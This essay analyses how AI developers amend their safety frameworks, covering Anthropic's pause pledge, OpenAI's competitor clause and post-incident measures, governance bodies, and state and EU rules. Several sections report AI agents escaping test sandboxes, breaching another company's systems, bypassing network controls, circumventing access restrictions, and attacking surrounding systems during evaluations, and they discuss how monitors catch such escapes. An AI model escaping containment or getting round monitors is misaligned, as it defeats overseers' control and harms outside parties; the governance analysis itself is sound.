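Anthropic foresaw competitive pressure. In version 1.0, it said it might relax a model's safeguards if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. But to avoid a "race to the bottom", it ruled out counting the effects of other companies' language models. By Holton's standard, a rule-maker shouldn't reopen a rule because of pressure it foresaw.

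Karnofsky largely concedes that the pressure wasn't new. He had been pushing for the revision since February 2025, and in his view its main purpose was to correct design flaws. He writes that neither a high risk from today's systems nor a sudden realisation that regulation was unlikely prompted it.

Anthropic had learned several things about how its rule worked. It had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it was in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer show that the biological risk was low but couldn't show that it was high either. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have safeguards against state-backed attackers ready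 by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something about as disruptive.

These findings are a good reason to revise the policy, but they don't by themselves justify dropping the pause, which was meant for cases where a model arrives before its safeguards are ready. To justify dropping it, Anthropic also has to show that pausing while competitors continue would do more harm than good. Neither reason is sufficient without the other, as in case (c) of the four-cell test, so Anthropic has to defend both.

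### Was the pledge unconditional?

Many people understood Anthropic's original policy as a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and the text of version 1.0 supports that reading almost completely. In bold type, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever it couldn't comply with its own safety procedures. According to GovAI, the only exception based on competitors' behavior was an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe.

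Version 2.0 broadened the exception in October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. But the exception was in a footnote, and GovAI says Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, written before version 3.0, had already called the company's presentation misleading because the policy didn't strictly require a pause.

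Karnofsky also writes that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals when he helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. That may be true, but thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments. His hopes don't determine what the company promised.

### Do broken commitments weaken later ones?

The promises in Anthropic's appendix can influence competitors only if those competitors believe Anthropic will keep them. In the two-developer example, a commitment has an expected gain of $7 million if there is a 30% chance that the rival will follow it. If the rival's doubts reduce that chance to 15%, the commitment has an expected loss of $6.5 million. A developer that amends a promise because others weren't cooperating can therefore make later cooperation harder.

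GovAI worries about this too, and about other companies using the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, but argues that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which GovAI already thought unlikely. Or it could have kept the pledge and used its escape clause later, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. GovAI would rather a company openly drop a commitment it wouldn't have kept.

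Karnofsky gives further reasons for not waiting. The staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for what they could achieve and one for what would make the risk low. He also thinks that using the clause while the evidence was ambiguous would have alarmed nobody and shown other companies that they could scrap such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

The critics have the stronger argument here. To use the old clause, Anthropic would have had to identify an actual competitor that was at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It rewrote the policy and released itself from the pause before identifying one. METR's original suggestion for such a clause, which Karnofsky quotes, was even stricter. It would have required a company to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, then tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

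Karnofsky's comments on risk assessment offer a stronger argument for the change. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models hadn't. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but a rule that discourages honest measurement can do serious harm, because every other safeguard depends on the measurements. Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have kept the pause in the rules, though Karnofsky would presumably object that a pause was still a bad idea.

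Several of these points are matters of fact, and anyone can check them against the texts.

| Claim | What the texts show |
|---|---|
| Anthropic foresaw competition | True. It discussed the effect of other companies' models in version 1.0 |
| It had always reserved the right to revise | True. Version 1.0 included a formal process for changing the safety levels |
| It had promised to pause whatever competitors did | Nearly true of version 1.0, but not of version 2.0 |
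| It didn't lower its existing safeguards | True of its main protections against misuse and theft, which it promised to maintain, but it weakened its commitments on future security |
| Careless competitors had already made restraint pointless | Not claimed. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet |
| The old requirements distorted safety work | The texts can't settle this, because it concerns what happened inside the company |

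Claims to have predicted the outcome also need checking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, said events had proved him right to call the policy empty. A reader quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong asked where he had said so beforehand.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states in advance when OpenAI may lower its own requirements in response to a competitor. It may do so if another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, and only in that area of capability. This is narrower than what Anthropic did, because the other developer must already have acted and the change affects only one kind of danger. OpenAI must also meet four conditions, some of which outsiders could check much more easily than others.

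| Condition | How outsiders could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rigorously confirms that the event has happened | Independent testers run the rival's model and try to get past its safeguards | They can't test a model that the rival hasn't released |
| It publicly acknowledges the adjustment | Look for the announcement | The clause sets no deadline |
| It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk | Compare estimates of the total risk with and without the adjustment | Nobody can observe either figure |
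| It stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to validate this | Run the same attacks on both models | Being better than a developer with no safeguards is easy |

The condition on overall risk can become easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 0.2% and weakening a filter would add 0.02 percentage points. That is a tenth of the existing risk, which sounds meaningful. If a careless rival has already raised the probability to 0.5%, the same addition is only a twenty-fifth of the existing risk. And if ten developers each add 0.02 points because they think it hardly matters, together they add 0.2 points, as much as the original risk. OpenAI could prevent this by stating, in percentage points, the largest increase it would accept, and by counting what other developers are likely to add for the same reason.

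Requiring a company to stay more protective than the other developer is also a weak limit, because it lets the least careful company determine how far everyone else can weaken their safeguards. If a rival's filter stops 5% of attacks, OpenAI could reduce its own from 90% to 10% and still meet the requirement. A fixed minimum, such as stopping 70% of attacks, would be safer.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any use of the clause, and using it without an announcement would break its own rule. But OpenAI may never need the clause, because the framework also allows a similar result in a less visible way. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor as part of an ordinary decision,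 and the framework doesn't say that the four conditions apply to that decision. To find out how much competitors had influenced OpenAI, an outsider would have to read its reasons for each release as well as look for announcements.

Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions the framework requires and which it only allows, and their broader conclusion is the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The competitor clause is a small example of this, since OpenAI makes most of the judgements itself. OpenAI has since described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the rewrite it announced in August 2026 could change the clause.

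### When competitors' conduct is a good enough reason

A developer that wants to cite competitors' actions to justify a rule change should write the condition into its framework beforehand, naming the capability and the missing safeguard. A suitable condition would be that the public can use a model that exceeds the developer's biology threshold and has a filter that stops fewer than 50% of a standard set of attacks.

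Someone other than the developer should then confirm that the condition is met, and the two-developer example shows how sure they need to be. If the first developer drops its filter, it gains $20 million if the rival has no filter and loses $50 million if the rival has one. It should therefore be more than 71% sure that the rival has no filter before it drops its own. Neither a rumour about a competitor's plans nor a lack of information would meet that standard. An independent laboratory could meet it for a released model, perhaps within weeks, by running the standard attacks. For an unreleased model, the laboratory would need the rival's cooperation, so a developer should probably not be able to cite such a model as a reason for change unless a government with access confirms the finding.

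The developer also needs a way to restore a safeguard it has weakened. OpenAI's clause doesn't cover what happens if the other developer later adds safeguards. Anthropic's appendix has the company match its competitors, but only once it has strong evidence about all of them. A simpler approach is to restore the original safeguard after a set period unless the developer tests the competitor's model again and gets the same result.

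If the rival has published its model's weights, the condition may never end, because nobody can recall the weights. The relaxation should then apply only to models no more capable than the published one. A more capable model would give attackers something they couldn't already get, so its developer should start again with the full safeguard.

Two developers with the same clause could also keep each other from restoring their filters. Each would cite the other's missing filter as its reason, and every new test would confirm that the other's filter was still missing. Neither would gain by restoring its filter alone, although both would be $70 million better off if they did it together. The laboratory could end the deadlock by setting a single date for both to restore their filters, provided they had agreed beforehand to accept it.

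## Changing rules after an incident

After a serious incident, a rule-maker usually has to act before it knows what went wrong. If an AI system has just broken into another company's computers during a test, it would be reckless to let similar tests continue for the months it might take to find the cause and draft an amendment. But a rule written in the first week rests partly on guesswork, and officials rarely want to repeal a safety rule. It therefore makes sense to deal with the emergency first and amend the permanent rule later.

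### The order of work

The rule-maker should begin by stopping or limiting the activity. This takes little evidence to justify, because a short stop usually costs much less than another incident. Suppose a stop costs $10 million a week and a repeat would do $500 million of damage. By the break-even formula, stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a repeat is above 2% a week. While the cause is unknown, few people could be confident that the chance is lower than that. Once engineers have found and fixed the cause, the chance may well be below 2%, and the activity can restart.

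A temporary rule then lets the safest work resume under stricter conditions. It should state which activities it covers, who can grant exceptions, what the investigation must find out and when the rule expires. If investigators expect to need six weeks and drafting an amendment would take another four, the rule could expire after ten weeks. By then, the rule-maker should either have amended the permanent rule based on the findings or be ready to let the temporary one lapse.

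A temporary rule with no expiry date can become permanent only because nobody reviews it. But if an investigation is slow, an expiry date could end the protection while the danger remains. The rule-maker can guard against this by allowing itself one extension, on condition that it publishes what it still doesn't know.

### Two legal models

US federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. The Administrative Procedure Act lets them skip this step for "good cause", when it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", but they must give their reasons in the rule. Agencies often use the exception to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect while they collect comments.

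Courts read the exception narrowly. In Jifry v. FAA (2004), a federal appeals court accepted it for rules that let the government revoke the licences of pilots it considered a security threat, because of the danger of more attacks like those of September 2001. In Mack Trucks v. EPA (2012), the same court rejected it for a rule that let a manufacturer pay penalties and keep selling engines that exceeded a pollution limit. The manufacturer had largely caused its own emergency. A developer that wanted to loosen a safeguard because its launch was a week away would be in much the same position.

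The Act doesn't require an interim rule to expire, so one can stay in force for years if the agency never finishes the rulemaking. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures addresses this problem more directly. It covers rules against pests, diseases and contaminated food, which countries must normally base on a risk assessment. Under Article 5.7, a country without sufficient scientific evidence can adopt a provisional measure based on the information available, but it must then seek the missing evidence and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

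How long it is reasonable to wait before reviewing a rule depends on the case. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Japan, which required exporters to test each variety of certain fruits separately to show that a pest treatment worked. One reason it found Japan's review of the requirement late was that the missing information would have been fairly easy to collect. A company has no Appellate Body to decide whether its review is late, so a fixed review date would suit a safety framework better.

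### What OpenAI did after the July breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the immediate response. The company stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then considered each remaining workload separately. It told Fortune (2026) in July that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report, which came out on August 26.

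On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. One way to reach this level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

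On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which had missed some training and tests because it concentrated on the work that OpenAI considered riskiest. If a monitor now reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

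OpenAI's explanations for its new safeguards don't quite match. According to Fortune (2026), it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* quotes its head of research as saying that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another such incident. The reasons are clearer when each measure is considered separately.

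| Measure | What prompted it | Basis in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stop runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The breach | None obvious, since OpenAI had rated no model "Critical" |
| Pause Astra work that lacks stricter controls | The finding on Astra | "Critical" models need safeguards during development |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Both | Clear only for Astra |
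| Monitor all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Both | Clear only for Astra |

For Astra, OpenAI was mostly applying a rule it already had. The framework requires OpenAI to pause only work that lacks adequate safeguards, though Fortune describes it as committing the company to pause at the "Critical" level.

OpenAI was doing more than its rule required for its other models. Models that it hadn't rated "Critical", and so didn't have to safeguard during development, had caused harm in a test. This evidence is a strong reason to amend the framework, and on August 18 the company promised to "evolve" it, but didn't say when.

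In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "Critical" rating and reported that the large training run had restarted on August 28. On September 20, a model in training bypassed OpenAI's network controls and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments for deploying a system in a given context. OpenAI wants to apply them earlier, during training, which is harder because the model's abilities are still changing. It called safety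 cases an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers current practice in research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家, the company is introducing a safety-case process, keeps frontier training environments off the live internet, and can halt output from models in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order.

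### Practice ahead of the written rule

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the promised framework by the end of November 2026. The posts listed under OpenAI's *Safety* heading from October 7 to November 9 include a new version of its rules for model behaviour, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that predates the breach. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an essay on November 30 proposing principles for standards for all developers to share, but the essay did not amend OpenAI's own rules.

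It was right to change practice before the framework. Drafting a good framework takes longer than tightening a sandbox, and a few months of experience should improve the draft. For example, OpenAI now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the models it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. The new practice was also stricter than the old text required, so it didn't break the rule. Anthropic's replacement of its autonomy tests in 2024 was more questionable because the company departed from what its policy specified.

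But after more than three months, the delay is becoming a problem. OpenAI can drop a practice as quickly as it adopted it, without publishing a new framework that readers could compare with the old one. Readers also can't easily tell which practices OpenAI requires and which it only hopes to achieve. In its August announcement, OpenAI requires monitoring for certain runs but says only that it will "aim" to issue alerts within 30 minutes. And where a law requires a developer to comply with its published framework, that duty probably doesn't cover practices the developer has described only in a blog post.

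OpenAI could have avoided most of this by publishing a one-page temporary rule in August. The rule would have listed the runs that needed monitoring, named the person who could approve exceptions and expired in, say, December. By that date, the company would have had to finish the framework, publicly renew the temporary rule or admit that the new requirements had lapsed.

### What one incident can support

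According to IT之家, OpenAI concluded from the July breach that it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. One breach is enough to support that conclusion, so a rule that assumed sandboxes were sufficient needs to change.

Estimating how often such breaches will happen is much harder. Suppose a developer has completed 1,000 similar test runs, and one led to a breach. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of a breach runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The result would be almost equally likely whether the true rate was 1 in 500 (27%) or 1 in 2,000 (30%). If a safeguard is justified at the higher rate but not at the lower one, the developer can't decide from this incident whether to keep it permanently. In practice, it may also be unclear which runs were similar enough to count.

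Evidence from other incidents would help. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. Even if all 80 are real, a rule-maker would need to know the total number of runs, because 80 incidents in 10,000 runs would be far more worrying than 80 in 10 million.

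Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that before the breach OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. A rule requiring a review after near misses would have given the company a chance to act weeks earlier.

### Overreaction and the last failure

After an alarming incident, a rule-maker can easily halt too much work. Halting all work with a dangerous model also halts research on making it safe. OpenAI reduced this disruption by moving safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments first. It also expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct some legitimate work, including defense against hackers, and said it would keep adjusting them. Excessive caution does less damage when the rule-maker says at the start that the restrictions are temporary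 and plans how to ease them.

A rule can also fit the last failure too closely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier incident during internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model got round restrictions on outside access to publish some results. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, added a monitor that could interrupt the model, and restored limited access. This was sensible, and the company says it saw no serious circumvention of the new safeguards afterwards. But those safeguards covered internal use of one model, and the July breach happened during an evaluation.

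In the September incident, a model found a way past network controls that OpenAI had tightened over the summer. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's broader monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and someone began investigating three minutes later. So after an incident, it is probably better to pair a specific fix with a general safeguard that doesn't depend on predicting the next way around the controls.

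### Replaying the incident

Developers can test a new safeguard by running it on a recording of the incident it should have stopped. OpenAI did this with its new monitoring. Business Today reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

The test was worth doing because a failure would have been strong evidence against the monitor. A pass is weaker evidence in its favour, because the designers knew what the July agents had done and could have built a monitor that recognised that incident and little else. The September alert is better evidence in that respect, since nobody had designed the system around the September incident, but a monitor that catches only half of all escapes would still have had a 50% chance of catching that one.

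The replay also leaves out false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 1,000 and a developer does 20,000 runs a day, staff get 20 false alarms a day and may stop taking them seriously. Given the warnings that OpenAI missed before July, the false alarm rate matters as much as how fast the alert arrives. The developer should run the same monitor, with the same settings, on a large sample of ordinary activity and publish both results.

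A recording can't show how an agent would react to a safeguard, and a real agent might try another route when blocked. A developer can test for this by putting the model back into a reconstruction of the original environment, but OpenAI warns that the model won't necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour again, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A rerun without misbehaviour could therefore mean that the safeguard worked or that the model never tried anything.

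OpenAI also built a new evaluation based on the breach, to see whether a model facing very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But if there were 100 tests, Astra's result would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and developers may be tempted to train later models to pass this particular evaluation.

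OpenAI also believes, based on its retrospective results, that the safeguards it was already using for public products would have prevented the July breach. This finding may matter more for the amendment. If it is correct, the main flaw in the company's rules was that they let staff test models without those safeguards. OpenAI could correct this by extending the safeguards to internal tests, except those that have to switch them off.

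### A delay that no incident prompted

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. He said the company was acting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", not in response to an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred.

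A precautionary tightening like this can still rest on evidence. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This suggests its security had been weaker than it realised, although Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Circumstances may have changed too, since attackers can use similar tools and a more capable model is more worth stealing. Anthropic can also learn from OpenAI's breach without having one itself. The phrase "a higher standard" fits all of these explanations, but it would also fit a change in preferences, if the company had simply become less willing to accept the same risk.

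Outsiders could better judge the decision if they knew the size of the risk the developer hopes to avoid. If a six-week delay cost $1 billion and the theft of the model would cause $100 billion of harm, the delay would be worthwhile if it made theft at least one percentage point less likely. Whether six weeks of security work can achieve that depends on which protections were missing in November.

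Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't confirm a delay took place, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and the company decides when the work is good enough. But it accepts that something in the schedule changed, and reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. This disclosure makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity, but it doesn't establish the reason. A shortage of chips, for example, could also have postponed the training.

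Anthropic could answer much of this by publishing the new standard before training starts, with a list of the requirements it didn't meet in November. An outside evaluator with access to the schedule and the security records could then check in January whether Anthropic had met them. If training began on time with several requirements still unmet, the standard would look like a pretext for the delay. If Anthropic postponed training again because one requirement was late, outsiders would have good reason to believe the standard mattered.

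Mathur also reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei said the company might lengthen the period over time. To decide whether it should, Anthropic could record when its staff find each serious problem with a new model. If they keep finding problems on day 12 or 13, two weeks is too short. If they keep looking but find nothing after the third day in model after model, the period may be longer than necessary.

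## Who may approve an amendment and what must be published

A developer can change its practice overnight, as OpenAI did after the July breach, but only those with authority over the written rule can amend it. A body can block an amendment if its consent is required, but not if the rule-maker only has to consult it. This difference matters most when an amendment would loosen a rule, because the people proposing it are often responsible for the launch that would benefit.

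### Anthropic's board and trustees

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of carrying out the policy) propose amendments, and the board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board can block an amendment, but the trustees can only advise. Anthropic designed the Trust to elect a majority of the directors, which gives the board some reason to listen, but stopping an amendment by replacing directors would be slow.

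The officer also interprets the policy and approves decisions to develop or release models. This is convenient because the person who runs into an unclear sentence can propose a better one. But it also lets the person deciding on a release interpret the rule that applies to it and propose changing that rule. The board is the main check on this, so what the board sees matters.

Once the chief executive and the officer have approved a Risk Report, Anthropic sends it to the board and the Trust with the internal reviewers' comments. The board also gets quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches. These updates would help the board judge an amendment. If several employees had reported that colleagues were ignoring a rule, and the executives then proposed to relax it, the board could ask whether the rule was flawed or only unpopular.

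Version 3.2 gave the trustees more power over outside review of these reports. Previously, Anthropic had to get such a review only if a report covered models past the automated-research threshold and omitted information that an outside researcher would need. It chose the reviewers after consulting the board and the Trust. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page, the trustees have had the power to request a review themselves and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The company must also brief them regularly. The approval power is a valuable veto because a company could otherwise pick reviewers who depend on it for work. The power to request a review is weaker unless the company has to grant the request.

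These powers concern Risk Reports, not the text of the policy. A reviewer assesses Anthropic's reasoning about risk and its redactions but isn't asked whether an amendment is justified. The review could still help indirectly, because if Anthropic cited a Risk Report's claim about current models to defend a looser threshold, the trustees could ask for an outside review of that report.

The board could remove the trustees' veto over Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors by amending the policy, and the trustees could only advise against the amendment. Anthropic could prevent this by requiring the Trust's consent to any amendment that reduces the Trust's powers.

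### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the company's Safety Advisory Group review proposed changes to the framework and make a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The leadership can decide without the group's recommendation, so the group can't stop a change by withholding one. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A member who kept objecting to amendments might not get another term.

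The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. So if the directors do nothing, an amendment fails at Anthropic but goes ahead at OpenAI. Reversal may also come too late. If OpenAI released a model under a looser rule and the board reversed the change a month later, the company could withdraw the model but couldn't undo any misuse that had already happened.

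| Body | Role in amending the main policy | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Propose | Yes, by not proposing |
| Anthropic's board | Approves | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Gives its views to the board | No |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | No |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designee | Decides | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and demands reports | No |
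| OpenAI's board | May reverse a decision | Not in advance, but it can undo the change |

OpenAI has a different procedure for its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote to meet its legal duties. It lists seven sources that may propose changes, including the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and the head of preparedness. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for compliance in the EU, "for oversight". The section describing this procedure has "approval" in its title but doesn't say who approves updates. Presumably the leadership does, and OpenAI could add a sentence to make this clear.

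A right to propose amendments is of little use if nobody has the staff to notice that a rule needs changing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. If the report is right, six other sources of proposals remain, but none of them, except perhaps the advisory group, is dedicated to tracking severe risks from new models.

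An advisory body's role can also shrink without any amendment. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence for every covered release. In its November 2026 post on managing risk, OpenAI writes that decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group. This could be loose wording, particularly as the post also covers research stages that the framework mostly doesn't. But if the company no longer has to consult the group, it has removed a check that the published framework still contains.

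### What changelogs and redlines show

A changelog is the rule-maker's summary of what it changed. A redline is a copy of the new text that marks every insertion and deletion. Readers need both, because a redline doesn't include the reasons for the changes and a changelog can omit some of them.

In mid-2026, Anthropic's policy page offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, by far the largest revision. This is understandable, because a redline of a complete rewrite would have been almost unreadable. But the changelog entry for version 3.0 is only two sentences long. It describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to Anthropic's announcement for a summary. This seems inconsistent with the policy's promise to record the differences in the changelog, and it may help explain why so many of the changes that Zhu counted went unmentioned.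 For a rewrite, the most useful record would be a table showing whether the company had kept, changed, moved or removed each old requirement.

The changelog was much better for version 2.2, which narrowed the security standard for insiders. It gives reasons for the change, which the policy page only describes. Anthropic argued that the biological threat it was guarding against involves large numbers of people using an unfiltered model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the model, and that the danger from automated research was mostly sabotage by the AI system itself. The argument involves no new finding, but outsiders can dispute it. They could object, for example, that one employee who stole and published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unfiltered model.

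OpenAI's changelog for its 2025 framework has twelve entries. In one, OpenAI states that it is giving less priority to safety drills because it considers continuous testing a more durable approach. In another, it describes the competitor clause as clarifying its "focus on marginal risk" and outlining how it will maintain responsible safeguards, but the changelog doesn't mention that the clause allows weaker protection.

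Anthropic keeps a better record of its safety goals than of its policy. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February, for instance, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would match all its bug bounty participants combined at finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 1, 2027. It reported finishing on October 6, after comparing the method with the bounties it ran between April and September. Readers can compare this result with what the company had expected, which they can rarely do for a policy amendment. Anthropic will find it harder to be as candid about a goal it misses.

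The goals are also less protected from change. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to share its Roadmap with staff, the board and the Trust, but the policy doesn't require anyone in particular to approve changes to it. So if the company moves a requirement from the policy to the Roadmap, the board no longer has to approve later changes to that requirement. Someone judging an amendment should therefore check whether each requirement still exists and which document it is in.

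### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must state in their frameworks how they will revise them, including any criteria that trigger an update. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

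The law doesn't require the state, or even the company's own board, to approve an amendment. It relies on publication, with a 30-day deadline, so a developer could amend its framework, release a model eight days later, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and publish its reasons 22 days after that. Anthropic's own policy is stricter about timing, requiring the company to publish a new version by the date it takes effect, but it requires only a record of the changes, not the reasons for them.

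California doesn't define "material", so the developer makes the first judgement, and only the attorney general can challenge it in court. If any model, user or attacker would get different treatment under the new text, the developer should assume that the change is material. This test is more useful than the length of the change, because a single footnote narrowed the insider standard, and replacing "would" with "may" changes only one word.

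Changing the law itself is slower. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider technological developments, the scientific literature, accepted standards, and whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would cover it. The legislature has to pass any change. The recommendations cover only who falls under the law, and nobody has a similar duty to reconsider what the law requires of developers.

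New York amended its RAISE Act before anyone had any experience of how it worked. The legislature passed the act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, which they did in 2026, before it was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The amended law drops the ban and follows California's law more closely, including the yearly review and the 30-day deadline for justifying material changes. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and report every year.

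Part of the argument for matching California was that SB 53 became law only after New York's legislature had voted, and two sets of rules cost more to follow than one. But that doesn't explain why New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases, because a developer can comply with such a ban in one state and a transparency law in another. Lawmakers must also have decided that the ban wasn't worth keeping.

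Anyone reading another state's measure, such as Illinois' SB 315, should likewise check which document it covers, which changes need a justification, when the justification is due and who can update the definitions.

Congress could make much of this irrelevant by overriding state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have largely done so. Such a law would move the power to amend the rules from the states to Congress, which may take years to revise a statute. A federal law that stops states from updating their own rules needs a review procedure at least as fast as the ones it replaces.

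### How the EU can change its rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 51 requires the European Commission to change this figure when necessary to keep up with technology. More efficient algorithms would be a good reason to lower it. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer could match a 10^25 model with only about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model individually, but it would have to make many such decisions if the figure were badly out of date.

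The Commission changes the figure through a delegated act, a kind of legislation that the Parliament and the Council of member states have authorised it to make. Under Article 97, the Commission consults national experts, adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Either of them can block the act by objecting within three months, but neither can rewrite it. Either can also extend the period by another three months. If neither objects, the new figure can take effect when the period ends. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to change the figure.

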